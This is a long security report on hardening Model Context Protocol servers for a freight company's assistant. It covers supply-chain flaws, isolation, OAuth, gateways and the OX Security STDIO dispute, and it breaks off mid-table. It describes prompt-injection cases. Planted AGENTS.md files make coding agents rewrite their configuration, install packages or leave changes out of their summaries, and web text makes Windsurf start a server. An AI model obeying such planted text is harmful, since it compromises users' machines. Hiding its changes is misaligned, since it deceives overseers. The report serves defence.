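In October 2026, researchers at Bloom Security disclosed that strangers could have used trusted publishing to take over more than 1,500 npm packages. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw exposed 1,500+ npm packages to takeover* (Zorz, 2026) explains that npm recorded the approved repository by its name, in the form "owner/repository", and didn't check the permanent number GitHub also gives each repository. If a maintainer renamed, moved or deleted the repository, somebody else could register the old name, add a workflow file with the right filename, and publish a new version of the package.

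The flaw applied only until the approved repository first published a version of the package, according to The Hacker News' *GitHub Tightens npm Publishing After Flaw Left 1,500+ Packages Vulnerable to Hijacking* (2026). GitHub also blocks the reuse of some popular repositories' names. The exposed packages averaged only several hundred downloads a month, though together they had more than a million.

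Bloom carried out the whole attack on its own package, and the resulting release had valid provenance that named the attacker's repository. In a real attack, the maintainer would already have chosen that name when setting up trusted publishing, so a customer who compared the two would have found a match. A tool that warns when a package loses its provenance would not have helped either, because the malicious release would have been the first from that repository and its provenance could have looked like an improvement.

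Bloom reported the flaw on 6 June and GitHub confirmed it three days later. On 2 October GitHub announced that new trusted-publishing configurations would expire unless used to publish a package within 48 hours. The first successful publication ties the configuration to the repository's permanent identity. Bloom doesn't know whether anyone exploited the flaw before this change.

Marlow could rely less on such checks by pinning hashes. If its lock file contains the hash of an earlier, harmless release, the installer will reject any other file, regardless of its provenance. Marlow would need to consider provenance again when it moves the pin to a new version.

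### Hashing and signing tool definitions

Marlow can hash the tool definitions that the email server sends, though not the start-up's code. Errico and colleagues found that almost all MCP hosts enable new tools automatically when a server adds them. If the email server added a mail-deletion tool overnight, the assistant could use it the next morning without anyone's approval.

Data Science & Engineering Experts' *MCP Security Checklist* advises operators to hash the definitions they have approved and check for differences. In Python, the calculation takes a few lines:

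```python
import hashlib, json

def fingerprint(tool):
    text = json.dumps(tool, sort_keys=True)
    return hashlib.sha256(text.encode()).hexdigest()
```

The function puts the definition's fields in a fixed order, so that a server sending the same fields in a different order doesn't cause a false alarm. It then hashes the whole definition, including the description of every input. Marlow's host would store one hash for each approved tool and compare it whenever it retrieves the tool list. If a hash was missing or different, the host would withhold the tool from the model and show a developer the old and new text. Errico and colleagues also want the host to tell the user that it has blocked a tool, because otherwise the assistant may seem broken.

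The same consultancy's *MCP Supply Chain Security* describes mcp-warden, a tool that makes this comparison during automated software builds. A build check is useful for servers that Marlow installs. But a remote server can change its definitions after the build, so the host should also check them on the live connection.

Dubey runs a WordPress agency that relies on MCP servers for support, publishing and customer records. His *MCP Servers Change Under You* (2026) reports that tool descriptions and input formats changed without notice and tools disappeared, while the agent carried on as if nothing had happened. Kraishan's census also found that about half of the servers with several versions had changed their registry entries. Most changes will be harmless, and if Marlow's developers receive an alert for every corrected spelling mistake, they may start approving changes without reading them.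 The host could send fewer urgent alerts by prioritising new tools, new inputs and changes to tools that send or delete data.

Hashing tool definitions would not have exposed postmark-mcp, because its extra line was in the code and the email-sending tool could keep the same name, description and inputs.

The software company Boomi wants the MCP specification to require signed tool descriptions and versions that nobody can alter. Signed definitions would let a host accept a publisher's genuine update and reject text from an intruder on the server who didn't have the signing key. This would help with an incident like the one at Smithery if the keys were stored elsewhere. Signing would not stop a dishonest publisher, who could sign a poisoned description. Marlow would still need its own saved copy of the definitions to see what had changed.

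## Limiting what a connected server can do

Suppose the volunteer's database server is malicious, even though it passed Marlow Freight's review and Marlow pinned its version. By default, the server can read every file the host's account can read and connect to any address on the internet. Marlow can remove most of this access in advance, without knowing which server is malicious.

### Isolating the process

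The simplest way to isolate STDIO servers is to run each one under its own account, without administrator rights. A container isolates a server further by giving it its own view of files and processes. Errico and colleagues want every MCP server to run in a container or virtual machine with a read-only file system and limits on processor, memory and disk use. They also say that a container should not inherit the host's credentials or environment variables, which are named settings that a program receives when it starts.

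The database server needs one of those variables, because the MCP specification has STDIO servers take their credentials from the environment. Marlow can pass that variable and no others. With an invented image name, the configuration might be:

```json
"database": {
  "command": "docker",
  "args": ["run", "--rm", "-i", "--read-only",
           "--user", "1000", "--cap-drop", "ALL",
           "--network", "db-only",
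           "-e", "DB_PASSWORD",
           "marlow/shipments-db@sha256:..."],
  "env": { "DB_PASSWORD": "..." }
}
```

Marlow's administrators have set up the `db-only` network so that the server can reach only the database. The server runs as an ordinary user, can't write to its own disk, and has no access to Marlow's other files.

Unlike most of the other controls, isolation works from the moment a server starts. In this container, the malware in the fake crypto-exchange servers would have found no wallets or saved passwords and could not have downloaded its second program.

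Containers share the machine's operating-system kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape its container. A program can escape more easily through a configuration mistake. Shen and colleagues describe a server that writes a harmful script to a host folder mounted inside its container, and another that uses access to the Docker socket (the channel for controlling Docker) to start a new container with the host's whole disk attached. Marlow's Git server would pose the first problem if it could write to a developer's working copy, because it could plant a command in the repository's configuration that Git would later run outside the container. If the assistant only needs to read code, giving the server a read-only copy avoids this.

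The main drawback is maintenance, since somebody has to build the images, map the folders each server needs and keep the container software up to date. The host also needs permission to start containers, which is itself powerful. Errico and colleagues suggest that companies with many servers compromise by running trusted ones locally, where they respond faster, and untrusted ones on a central remote system that is easier to monitor.

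### Restricting files and network destinations

An MCP client could use a feature called Roots to tell a server which folders to work in, but the server could ignore it. noze's *MCP 2026-07-28* lists Roots among the features that the current specification deprecates. The operating system or container therefore has to enforce file limits. A server's own setting is not enough, as the `--repository` restriction in Anthropic's Git server had no effect for months.

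He and colleagues recommend limiting a server's outbound connections to what its tools need. The database server needs only one address. The list is harder to write for a server that calls several web services, because the documentation may not mention them all. *Evaluating Privilege Usage of Agents with Real-World Tools* describes a test environment that ran ten MCP servers behind a program that intercepted and recorded their requests to outside services. Marlow could run a new server this way for a week with invented data to see which addresses it contacts, then permit only those the server had a reason to contact.

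An attacker can still send data to a permitted address. If a server may contact GitHub, for example, it can upload stolen files to the attacker's GitHub account. A server with no internet access can instead return a tool result with instructions that make the model send the data through the email server.

Marlow can't restrict the network connections of the ticketing and email servers, but it should restrict those of its own host. When a client logs in to a remote server, the server supplies web addresses for the client to fetch. According to Model Context Protocol guidance, a malicious server can supply the address of a machine inside the company's network, or of the internal service from which cloud computers obtain their credentials. The guidance advises developers to consider sending these requests through an egress proxy, which checks outgoing traffic and blocks requests to internal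 addresses.

### Narrow and short-lived credentials

The assistant has to look up customers and shipments, so its database account needs to read those two tables. It doesn't need to delete rows, read staff salaries or create new accounts. If Marlow's database administrator sets those limits in the database, they apply to everything the volunteer's program does.

Each server should have its own credential. If the database server and a reporting program share a password, Marlow can't revoke one's access without revoking the other's, and the database's logs won't show which of them made a request. Credentials that expire after an hour are less useful to a thief than a password that works for years, although a hostile server that is still running will receive the next one.

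Narrow credentials take time to set up, and they cause failures when somebody adds a feature and forgets to extend the permissions. They also don't prevent misuse of the access they allow. The database server can still read every customer's address, because the assistant's job requires it. Marlow could reduce this exposure by letting the account see only shipments from the past 90 days, which would probably cover most support tickets.

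### How MCP authorization works

Remote servers need a way to recognise their users. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), part of the current specification, describes this sequence for servers that use HTTP:

1. The client sends a request without an access token. The server refuses it with error 401 and says where to find its login details, ideally with the scopes that the request needs.
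2. The client looks up the authorization server, which is the service that logs users in and issues tokens, and identifies itself there.
3. The client opens the user's browser. The user logs in and approves the scopes. The client's request names the MCP server that the token is for.
4. The browser returns a one-time code. If the reply also identifies the authorization server, the client checks that it is the one it chose, then exchanges the code for a token.
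5. The client attaches the token to every request. The MCP server must check that the token was meant for it, reject any other token, and never forward the client's token to another service.

If a later action needs more permission, the server refuses it with a 403 error that lists the missing scopes. The client can then ask the user to approve them, so Marlow could start the email server with few permissions and add others only when the assistant needs them.

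Naming the server in step 3 and checking the token in step 5 prevent one service from reusing a token meant for another. Both have been mandatory since June 2025 for servers that implement authorization, but WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, writes that many developers still omit them. A server that skips the check and forwards tokens also makes incidents harder to investigate, because the next service's logs may show the server's requests as coming from the wrong party.

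An attacker can also exploit a server that sends users to another company's login page by registering a new client with the server and sending a user a link. If the user has approved the server before, the login page may skip the consent screen, and the attacker gets access to the user's account. Model Context Protocol therefore requires these servers to get the user's consent separately for each client.

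None of this protects Marlow from a hostile start-up. The token that Marlow's host sends to the email server limits what the host can request, but the start-up can ignore those limits on its own machines. The start-up needs separate permission from the company that hosts Marlow's mailboxes, and that permission determines how much mail it can read. Marlow's administrator should restrict that permission, for instance to sending from one shared support address.

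### Why many servers have no login

Authorization is optional in MCP. In July 2026, *Exposed by Design* (Padilla, 2026) measured how many internet-facing servers use it. Over four rounds, Padilla searched eleven sources, including package registries and indexes of internet-connected machines, and confirmed 640 working servers. Of the 414 that went through the full set of security tests, 380 (91.8%) did not use OAuth. The tests also uncovered 68 reportable vulnerabilities, including SQL injection. At the time of writing, Padilla had published 19 of them and was withholding the other 49 to give the maintainers time to respond.

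Some of the servers in the 91.8% figure required a fixed token or an API key, so not just anybody could use them, although some of the tokens were empty or easy to guess. The tools on 106 of 464 servers (23%) needed no credential in the only round that counted such servers. The full tests left out servers that immediately refused every request, so poorly protected servers are probably overrepresented among the 414.

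A larger study found more OAuth. Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, identified 7,973 live servers:

| Login method | Servers | Share |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,233 | 40.55% |
| OAuth | 2,428 | 30.45% |
| Fixed token or API key | 2,312 | 29.00% |

About 70% of the servers had no OAuth. The researchers looked at a random selection of the servers without any login, and most were tests or demonstrations with no sensitive data. One was a company's customer-management system meant for internal use. Anyone who connected could search more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and home or business addresses.

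Padilla blames the defaults more than individual developers. MCP's designers started with local servers, which other computers can't reach, and added web connections later. A common starter command produces an HTTP server without a login, and hosting platforms then give it a public address. Developers who experiment this way may not intend the server to last, and 193 of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed on 21 July were gone three days later. But the servers that Padilla rated critical were more likely to stay up, and only nine of those 41 disappeared.

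The effort of implementing OAuth is another likely reason. The specification's OAuth rules have changed in every revision since March 2025, and a fixed key is much simpler for a server with one user. OAuth is also difficult to implement correctly. Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers that used it and found at least one flaw in every one, 325 in total. Flaws in dynamic client registration, which lets a client register itself automatically, affected 96.6% of the servers. The researchers had selected servers that offered this kind of registration, so the percentage doesn't apply to all OAuth servers. The July 2026 specification has since deprecated dynamic client registration.

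Marlow can check the start-up's email server by sending a request without a token. If the server doesn't refuse it, strangers may be able to read staff mail.

### Routing calls through a gateway

A gateway is a program between the host and its servers that examines each tool call and can refuse it. Errico and colleagues suggest using one to remove personal data from results, keep passwords out of tool inputs and filter instructions from text before the model reads it. These filters have to recognise harmful text, so they are less predictable than access rules, which depend on the caller, the tool and what the call would affect.

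Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested how much protection access rules add. A script made the same 18 harmful requests under several configurations, so the results don't depend on whether an attack would have led a model to make them. One request was to forward a secret to an outsider from an account allowed only to read a calendar note. The script also ran 25 legitimate tasks.

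All 18 attacks succeeded when there were no checks on execution. Eleven succeeded against a set of common controls, including scans of tool descriptions and approval prompts that the operator always accepted. None succeeded when a gateway and server enforced access rules, and all 25 legitimate tasks still worked. Liu's own system, HCP, enforced the same rules in a single program and had the same result.

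Liu designed both the rules and the attacks, so the perfect score is unsurprising. It shows that the rules work as intended, but the 18 attacks may not cover everything an attacker might try. A second test used a DeepSeek model on 24 tasks from AgentDojo, a public set of simulated email, travel, banking and messaging tasks. Without controls, the attacker reached four goals. Both of Liu's systems blocked all of the attacker's calls, but four successes are too few to estimate how much a gateway would reduce attacks in general.

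The rules add very little delay, with HCP adding about 0.3 milliseconds to a file copy. Writing them is the larger burden, since Marlow has to decide in advance who may do what, and a strict rule can block a legitimate request with slightly unusual inputs. The current version of MCP makes gateways easier to run because they can now direct traffic by reading a short header instead of the whole message (Model Context Protocol, 2026). A gateway that decides permissions from the header must also confirm that the message matches it, because one of Liu's attacks made the two differ.

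A gateway doesn't monitor what a STDIO server does outside its tool calls, and it can miss sensitive data in a permitted call. If Marlow's rule allows email to the customer who opened a ticket, a model influenced by an attacker can include other customers' details in that email. Liu could prevent such leaks by giving the model a reference to protected data instead of the data itself and having the gateway control where the data goes. This works only if the model can't read the data another way, and an assistant that writes personal apologies has to read some of it.

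### Asking the user to approve actions

An approval prompt lets a person stop a call that the rules permit but nobody wanted. The dispatcher at Marlow would probably notice an apology addressed to a stranger if the prompt showed every recipient and the whole message. Cursor's prompt in the tool-poisoning experiment did not show the full contents of the call.

Approving tool calls doesn't protect against code that runs when a server launches. The November 2025 revision of the specification partly addressed this by calling for explicit user consent before a client installs or runs a local server (Auth0, 2026). The user then sees the command but can't tell from it what the downloaded program will do.

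Prompts also take time, and people stop reading them. If Marlow's assistant sent 200 emails a day and each approval took 15 seconds, staff would spend 50 minutes a day approving email. Most messages would be fine, so after a week staff would approve many out of habit. Marlow should save prompts for unusual actions, such as a message to more than ten people or to an address outside the customer database. A user's approval also should not override the access rules, because an attacker who can persuade the model can often persuade the user too.

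### Logging

Without logs, Marlow may never learn which customers' data a server took, though logs don't prevent the theft itself. He et al. recommend that servers record every tool call with its full inputs. A hostile server can leave entries out, so the host or gateway should keep its own record. The current specification also deprecates MCP's logging feature, through which servers sent log messages to clients.

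Tool-call logs don't record what a server does between calls. Marlow can also log the two STDIO servers' network connections from outside the container. It can't do that for the ticketing and email servers, but the mailbox provider may keep a record of messages read and sent. Marlow could compare that record with the host's log. A sent message that the assistant never requested would be strong evidence of misuse.

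Full inputs include customers' names, addresses and sometimes passwords that people typed into tickets. This makes the logs another store of sensitive data, so Marlow should limit who can read them and should delete them after a set period.

### What a hostile server could still do at Marlow

After these changes, each server could still do some harm:

| Server | Access it needs | Harm left if it is hostile |
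|---|---|---|
| Git | A read-only copy of one repository; no network | Give the model false code or hidden instructions |
| Database | Read access to recent customers and shipments; connection to the database only | Return false records; use hidden instructions to make the model leak real ones |
| Ticketing | The tickets its vendor already stores | Read, alter or invent tickets; give the model hidden instructions |
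| Email | Permission to send from one support address | Copy, change or withhold outgoing messages; send fraudulent email in Marlow's name |

The Git and database servers can now send data out only through the model and the email server. Marlow's developers could narrow this route by having the host fill in a fixed apology template with each customer's own details. The model would choose which customers to contact, but could not write the text or add recipients. The host would have to query the database directly for the addresses, because a hostile database server could return an attacker's address as a customer's. Staff could no longer ask for a differently worded email, but that is a reasonable trade-off when the assistant writes to hundreds of people.

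The harm the email server could still do is harder to reduce, because any company that sends Marlow's email can read and change it. If Marlow can't accept that, it needs a different supplier.

### Protecting the configuration file

All the limits on the two STDIO servers depend on the host's configuration file. Someone who can edit that file can remove the container from the database entry or add a server of their own, and the host will launch it. Attackers have begun using coding agents to make such edits.

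Forever Security's *Markdown Is the New Executable* (October 2026) describes a malicious file called AGENTS.md that the company found in a customer's Downloads folder. Coding agents look for a file with this name in the folder where they start, and follow its instructions. This one looked like ordinary engineering notes, but it contained instructions for the agent to change its own configuration and install a malicious package. Forever Security's monitoring software blocked the package before any code ran.

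Forever Security then reproduced the attack on OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. VPNLab.io's *AGENTS.md in Downloads hijacks Codex and Claude Code* (2026) reports that Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. Forever Security also showed that a web page can save such a file to the Downloads folder without a click, but it doesn't know whether the customer's file arrived that way. About half of the company's customers run coding agents in that folder.

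Forever Security argues that OpenAI and Anthropic have nothing to patch, because the agents are designed to follow these files. That seems too generous, since an agent could ask before it changes its own configuration, and He and colleagues recommend explicit approval for changes that add a server. But the vendors seem to take a view similar to Forever Security's on folder permissions. Mindgard's *Approve Once, Exploit Forever* found that a user who approves a project folder in Claude Code, Codex or Gemini CLI also approves later changes to its files. Mindgard reported this to the vendors in February 2026, and all three closed the reports.

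Instruction and settings files can also arrive with other people's code. NVIDIA describes a library that writes a harmful AGENTS.md when it detects Codex, with instructions to omit the agent's changes from its summaries. Google Cloud found a malicious settings file inside a supposed coding challenge and linked it to a group of attackers it was already tracking. Security scanners missed the file for several days.

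On Marlow's own server, the assistant only needs to read its configuration file, so a different account can own the file and deny the assistant write access. The developers could keep the approved version with their source code and require a second person to review each change. Their laptops are harder to protect because a coding agent normally runs with the developer's permissions and can write to any file the developer can. Running the agent in a container that holds only the current project would keep it away from other tools' settings. Developers should also never start an agent in the Downloads folder.

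### Which layers have few defences

Marlow could buy some of these controls instead of building them. Rostamzadeh, Narula and colleagues (2026), in *MCP-DPT*, sorted 49 attacks into six layers according to who could stop each one first. They then judged how many of the attacks in each layer 13 existing security products and research systems could detect, block or limit. The averages here are calculated from their figures:

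| Layer | Example of an attack | Best single defence | Average of the 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registry and supply chain | A malicious server registered under a harmless description | 100% | 26% |
| Server and tool execution | Calls to a server with weak authentication | 50% | 24% |
| Model | Prompt injection | 44% | 16% |
| Host application | Theft of stored credentials | 38% | 14% |
| Client and development kit | A flaw like the one in mcp-remote | 36% | 12% |
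| Network transport | Interception of messages | 50% | 8% |

The network layer has the lowest average coverage, and ten of the 13 defences cover none of its attacks. But the layer contains only four attacks, so each one covered adds 25 percentage points to a product's score. The comparison also leaves out general security tools. Ordinary HTTPS already protects messages from interception, which may be why few MCP products try to do so.

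Rostamzadeh and colleagues also call the supply chain underprotected, although it has the highest average and the only perfect score in their figures. They assessed what the products were designed to do without running them. ToolHive's 100% therefore means it has a relevant feature for each supply-chain attack on the list, but it could still miss many real cases.

The low scores for hosts and clients matter more to Marlow, whose developers wrote their own host. A product can scan a tool description or block an unknown server without any rules specific to freight. It won't include the rule that an apology should go only to customers with a delayed shipment, so Marlow's developers have to write that themselves.

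## Deciding who must fix a flaw in a shared protocol

Marlow Freight has to guard its configuration file because the host will run any command in it. On 15 April 2026, four researchers at OX Security, a company that sells software-security products, argued that this behaviour is a vulnerability in MCP itself. They asked Anthropic to fix it at the source, and Anthropic replied that the behaviour was expected. The two sides still disagree, and a dozen other projects have had to deal with the consequences separately.

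### How a setting becomes a command

To start a STDIO server, an application gives the development kit a command and its arguments. The security company Cantina read the source code of the Python and TypeScript kits and found that both pass these values to the operating system, which starts the program. For Marlow's database server, the Python version might be:

```python
server = StdioServerParameters(
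    command="/opt/mcp/database/bin/shipments-db-server",
    args=[]
)
```

The kit's behavior is safe here because Marlow's developers chose the program. It becomes dangerous if `command` or `args` contains text from an outsider, for instance from a web form for adding servers, because the outsider can then start any program on the machine. According to OX Security's *The Mother of All AI Supply Chains*, if the program is not an MCP server, the application gets an error, but only after the command has run.

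The researchers first noticed this in GPT Researcher, an open-source research assistant that let users configure their own STDIO server. ITPro's *AI agents using Anthropic MCP could be a vector for supply chain* reports that they initially blamed an adapter from LangChain, a popular framework for building agents. They then traced the behaviour to the official MCP kit beneath it.

The kit provides only one of the three things that Cantina says an attack needs, a function that starts programs. The other two are a route by which untrusted text reaches that function and a client with enough privileges to make the attack worthwhile.

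### The affected products and their CVE records

OX Security's *MCP Supply Chain Advisory* divides the affected products into four groups:

- Web applications with a form for adding MCP servers. LangFlow, an open-source tool owned by IBM, gives a session token to anyone who asks, so an attacker doesn't need an account. LiteLLM and Bisheng require a login, but anybody can register with Bisheng.
- Applications whose forms accept only certain programs. Flowise and Upsonic allowed `npx`, which has an option for running another command, so OX put the forbidden command in the arguments.
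- Coding assistants that can edit their own MCP configuration. Hostile text on a web page could make the code editor Windsurf add a server and start it without asking.
- Applications with a hidden STDIO option. DocsGPT and Letta offered users only remote servers, but the software behind the form still accepted STDIO settings if somebody altered the request.

OX calls the Windsurf attack "zero-click", although in its demonstration the victim first visited the attacker's website and copied a prompt. The other assistants that OX tested, including Cursor and Claude Code, asked for at least one approval.

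OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* includes a different fourth group, MCP registries. Nine of 11 registries accepted a harmless test server. Changing how the kits start programs would not fix this failure of review.

The advisory has 12 CVE records. This table combines it with OX's announcement and VentureBeat's *200,000 MCP servers expose a command execution flaw*, which gives the state of some fixes on 1 May 2026:

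| Product | CVE record | Way in | Fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiteLLM | CVE-2026-30623 | Form, with login | 1.83.7-stable |
| Bisheng | CVE-2026-33224 | Form, with open registration | Released; no version given |
| GPT Researcher | CVE-2025-65720 | Form | None listed |
| Agent Zero | CVE-2026-30624 | Form | None listed |
| LangBot | CVE-2026-54449 | Form, with login | None listed |
| Fay | CVE-2026-30618 | Form | None listed |
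| Jaaz | CVE-2026-30616 | Network request | None listed |
| Langchain-Chatchat | CVE-2026-30617 | Form | None listed |
| Upsonic | CVE-2026-30625 | Restricted form | Only a warning, from 0.72.0 |
| Flowise | CVE-2026-40933 | Restricted form | Released; sources disagree on whether it is complete |
| Windsurf | CVE-2026-30615 | Prompt injection | None confirmed |
| DocsGPT | CVE-2026-26015 | Hidden option | Released after 0.15.0 |

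An entry of "None listed" may be out of date, so an operator should also check the project's own advisories. OX lists Flowise versions above 3.1.0 as affected, but may have meant versions below 3.1.0. OX's announcement also lists Bisheng's vulnerability number for Jaaz, so anyone using it to look up Jaaz's flaw would have found the wrong record.

The advisory lists no CVE number for LangFlow or Letta, although Letta has repaired its own hosted service. OX reported the LangFlow flaw on 11 January 2026 and was first acknowledged directly on 18 March. None of the 12 records covers the MCP kits, so a company that writes its own host and checks only the kit's records will find no warning about this behaviour.

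### OX's case for one fix at the source

OX argues that the kits for Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust all start programs the same way, so every project built on them inherits the risk. A single change would protect them all. Otherwise, thousands of developers would each have to notice the danger. "Developers are not security engineers," the researchers wrote, according to ITPro. They also object that the kits don't warn developers who pass users' text to them.

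The Hacker News lists five earlier CVE records that arose from the same issue, in products including MCP Inspector, the chat application LibreChat and Cursor. Carelessness alone does not explain why several teams made the same mistake.

But teams can repeat a mistake without sharing code. *Google, JPMorgan and two governments fixed the same MCP flaw* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes five organisations whose MCP servers could be made to send requests to internal systems. Syed Anas Mohiuddin, who reported all five, had predicted that teams with no common code or owner would produce this flaw. JPMorgan's server had two tools that fetched web content, and only one checked the destination. JPMorgan had copied the component from an AWS project that never fetched addresses supplied by the caller, so later changes introduced the flaw. Each organisation had to repair its own server, and Google published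 CVE-2026-14540 for its database toolbox.

The STDIO problem differs because the applications share a kit, so its maintainers could help all of them at once by changing it. Whether they should change it depends on what that would break.

### Anthropic's case for leaving it to applications

According to ITPro, Anthropic told OX that it did "not consider this a valid security vulnerability" because the attack needs the user's explicit permission to change a file. That is a reasonable answer for most of the coding assistants, but it doesn't address LangFlow, where a stranger could submit a command without the machine owner's approval.

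VentureBeat makes a broader argument that also covers the web applications. A STDIO connection exists to start programs on the machine where it is configured, so anyone who controls the configuration is allowed, by design, to run programs there. LangFlow's mistake was to give strangers that control. Python's own function for starting programs is just as powerful, and few people would call Python vulnerable because a website passed its visitors' text to that function.

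The comparison has a weakness. Most developers know it is dangerous to let visitors run commands, but "add an MCP server" looks like a connection setting, so they may not realise that the form they have built lets visitors run programs.

bdtechtalks reports in *The 'by design' security flaw of Model Context Protocol (MCP)* that LangChain and Microsoft also called the behaviour expected, and that LangChain holds application authors responsible for checking input. Some vendors told OX that their products run the commands in a sandbox. OX accepts that a sandbox protects other users' data, but an attacker could still use the vendor's machines to mine cryptocurrency.

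MCP's maintainers agree with OX about what the code does. Their meeting notes from 31 March 2026, which Cantina quotes, include the line "STDIO = arbitrary local binary execution". It's less clear who could have approved a change. OX sent its request to Anthropic, which had donated MCP to a foundation a month before OX first contacted the company. Changes to the standard now go through the project's maintainers.

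Anthropic has the stronger argument about who introduced these flaws, because only the application can check whether a command came from an administrator or a stranger. But OX is more persuasive about prevention, because its researchers and others keep finding the same flaw, and the kits' maintainers could make the mistake less likely even if they didn't cause it.

### What each remedy would break

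OX proposed several changes, which flyingpenguin's *Ox Security Report* lists as four. Cantina recommends a fifth that applications can adopt without waiting for anyone:

| Remedy | What it would prevent | What it would break or miss |
|---|---|---|
| The kit starts only servers that have a manifest (a file describing the server) | Free-form commands | Private and unfinished servers, unless their developers can write their own manifests |
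| The kit blocks high-risk programs | The simplest attacks | Servers that need those programs; attacks that use a permitted program |
| The kit requires a "dangerous mode" setting for commands that can vary | Accidental use by developers who didn't know the risk | Existing applications, until their developers add the setting |
| Marketplaces require manifests signed by verified developers | Some malicious servers from unknown publishers | Small publishers who can't or won't get verified; all the flawed web forms |
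| The application offers a catalogue of approved servers | Outsiders choosing a command | Users' freedom to add their own STDIO servers |

A list of approved programs in the kit would offer little protection if it permitted `npx`, `uvx`, `python` or `docker`, as Flowise found, because each of these can run almost anything. But many MCP servers start through them, so excluding them would block a large share of legitimate servers. The list would also have to allow for private paths like the one to Marlow's database server.

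A shared library can adopt a safer default even when existing programs depend on the old one, as PyTorch did when it restricted what it loads from model files. The restriction works because most model files only need to contain numbers, so PyTorch can refuse anything else. An MCP server is a program, so the MCP software development kit can't accept only a harmless part of it.

The "dangerous mode" setting would take the least effort. OX's example adds `allow_unsafe_command_execution=True` to the call. The kit can't detect where a piece of text came from, so a developer could copy the setting from a tutorial without thinking, as many do with `trust_remote_code`. But the name would at least alert some developers, and reviewers could search for it.

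With a catalogue, the user chooses a server by name and the application supplies the command. Leaving out passwords, Marlow's might look like this:

```python
CATALOGUE = {
    "database": StdioServerParameters(
        command="/opt/mcp/database/bin/shipments-db-server",
        args=[]),
    "git": StdioServerParameters(
        command="/opt/mcp/git/bin/mcp-server-git",
        args=["--repository", "/srv/code"]),
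}

def server_for(choice):
    return CATALOGUE[choice]
```

A request for any other name causes an error and starts nothing. Both the command and the arguments are fixed, which closes the route that OX used against Flowise. OX suggested a similar list to Anthropic, in which developers would set the commands and users would choose among them. The maintainers could add such a function to the kits and keep the existing one, so existing applications would still work.

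A catalogue suits a company assistant better than a developer tool, because developers often need to run a server they have just written. For them, it is more practical to show the full command in an approval prompt and run the server in a container.

### Downloads, servers and victims

OX's announcement gives three large numbers, and they measure different things.

The 150 million is a count of downloads, which OX Security attributes to the Python, TypeScript, Java and Rust kits, although its *150M+ Anthropic Downloads Exposed to Takeover* gives "50M+" beneath the title. In July 2026, Anthropic put downloads of the kits at more than 400 million a month, and the Model Context Protocol project put them at close to 500 million. At those rates, 150 million downloads take nine to eleven days, so most must be repeats.

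A download also doesn't show how anyone used the kit. Some projects only build servers, some connect only over HTTP, and others start fixed commands, as Marlow does. None of these has the flaw that OX describes.

The figure of about 7,000 comes from a scan that, according to VentureBeat, found servers on public internet addresses with STDIO active. A STDIO server talks only to the program that started it and normally has no network address, so the scan presumably found applications that can start such servers. Some of these applications may require a login or allow only fixed commands. OX also used the search engine Shodan to find more than 915 public copies of LangFlow. The LangFlow count is more informative because OX showed that a stranger could run commands on LangFlow, though some owners may have added their own protection.

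OX estimated the 200,000 by extrapolating from its scan, which implies about 28 unseen servers for every one it found. OX describes the number both as "up to 200,000" and as "200K+", so it isn't clear whether it is a maximum or a minimum. The estimate also depends on unseen servers being similar to visible ones, but many are probably on private networks, where a stranger can't reach the form.

OX's best evidence of real exposure is that its researchers ran commands on six live commercial platforms, though the advisory doesn't report any victims.

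### What has changed since the disclosure

Nine days after OX's first contact in January 2026, Anthropic changed the project's security policy to advise caution with STDIO adapters. VentureBeat quotes the researchers as saying, "This change didn't fix anything." The change did alert developers who read the policy to the risk, but not those who didn't read it.

The July 2026 specification did not change this behaviour. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) lists nine major and 12 minor changes, and none restricts which command a client may start. Model Context Protocol's *stdio* (2026) has detailed rules for messages, shutdown and restarts, but none for permitted commands. Kale (2026), in *MCP's new spec turns a planted prompt into a stolen credential*, argues that the new version moves enforcement from the protocol to endpoints and developers, which is the opposite of what OX wanted.

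The Model Context Protocol project's current security page is more explicit than Anthropic's short reply. According to the page, a malicious STDIO server can already run code because the client started it, and the SDK's stdio transport "is not a sandbox." Anyone who runs these servers with reduced privileges has to enforce the limits independently.

The Model Context Protocol guidance for November 2025 already required one-click installers to show the exact command, so the rule wasn't a response to OX's publication. It helps with coding assistants, where the person approving the command owns the machine, but in a public web application the user who sees the command could be the attacker.

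The maintainers could still change the protocol. Model Context Protocol lists STDIO process isolation as an area where the work of its security and transports groups overlaps, though that doesn't commit either group to a change. Any change could take a long time. If the maintainers deprecated free-form commands in the release planned for 30 March 2027, the twelve-month minimum deprecation period would keep them in the specification until the end of March 2028. An optional safeguard in the kits could arrive much sooner.

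Most of the practical progress has been in applications. In response to an earlier report, Cursor stopped its agent from writing to sensitive MCP files without approval. VentureBeat doubts that an approval means much if the prompt doesn't explain that the change will run a program. Each repair also covers only one product, so a company that updates LiteLLM can still create the same flaw in its own software.

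### A procedure for triage

A team that finds a flaw like this can decide what to do before anyone settles the argument about blame:

1. Find where untrusted input enters. Search the code for `StdioServerParameters`, `StdioClientTransport`, `MultiServerMCPClient` and `"stdio"`, then trace the command, arguments, working folder and environment variables back to whoever can change them. Check what the server accepts as well as what the form displays, because DocsGPT and Letta hid the option without disabling it.
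2. Find the layer where a fix would protect the most users without stopping legitimate ones. If the kit breaks one of its own rules, report it to the kit's maintainers. If the kit works as documented and an application gives strangers control over it, report it to the application's maintainers. A proposal for a safer default can go to the MCP project at the same time.
3. Decide who must act in the meantime. This is usually the operator, who can take the application off the public internet, turn off STDIO servers, restrict who may add one, or run them in a container.
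4. Give each fix a record that names the product users have to update or change. GitHub assigns CVE numbers for the official MCP kits. Their maintainers also check whether a flaw in one kit affects the others, so that they can publish the fixes together.

Some flaws must be fixed in both the kit and the application, such as the TypeScript kit's acceptance of login tokens meant for other services (CVE-2026-111771). KIberblick lists the corrected versions as 1.32.0 for the older package and 2.3.0 for the newer one. The fix also requires the application's developer to change a setting, so a scanner that checks only version numbers would report the application as repaired even if the developer had not done so. A company that distributes the application should publish its own record of the flaw, because customers can't tell from the kit's record whether the setting was changed.

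Applied to four cases, the procedure gives these results:

| Flaw | Who can fix it for most users | Who must act meanwhile | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
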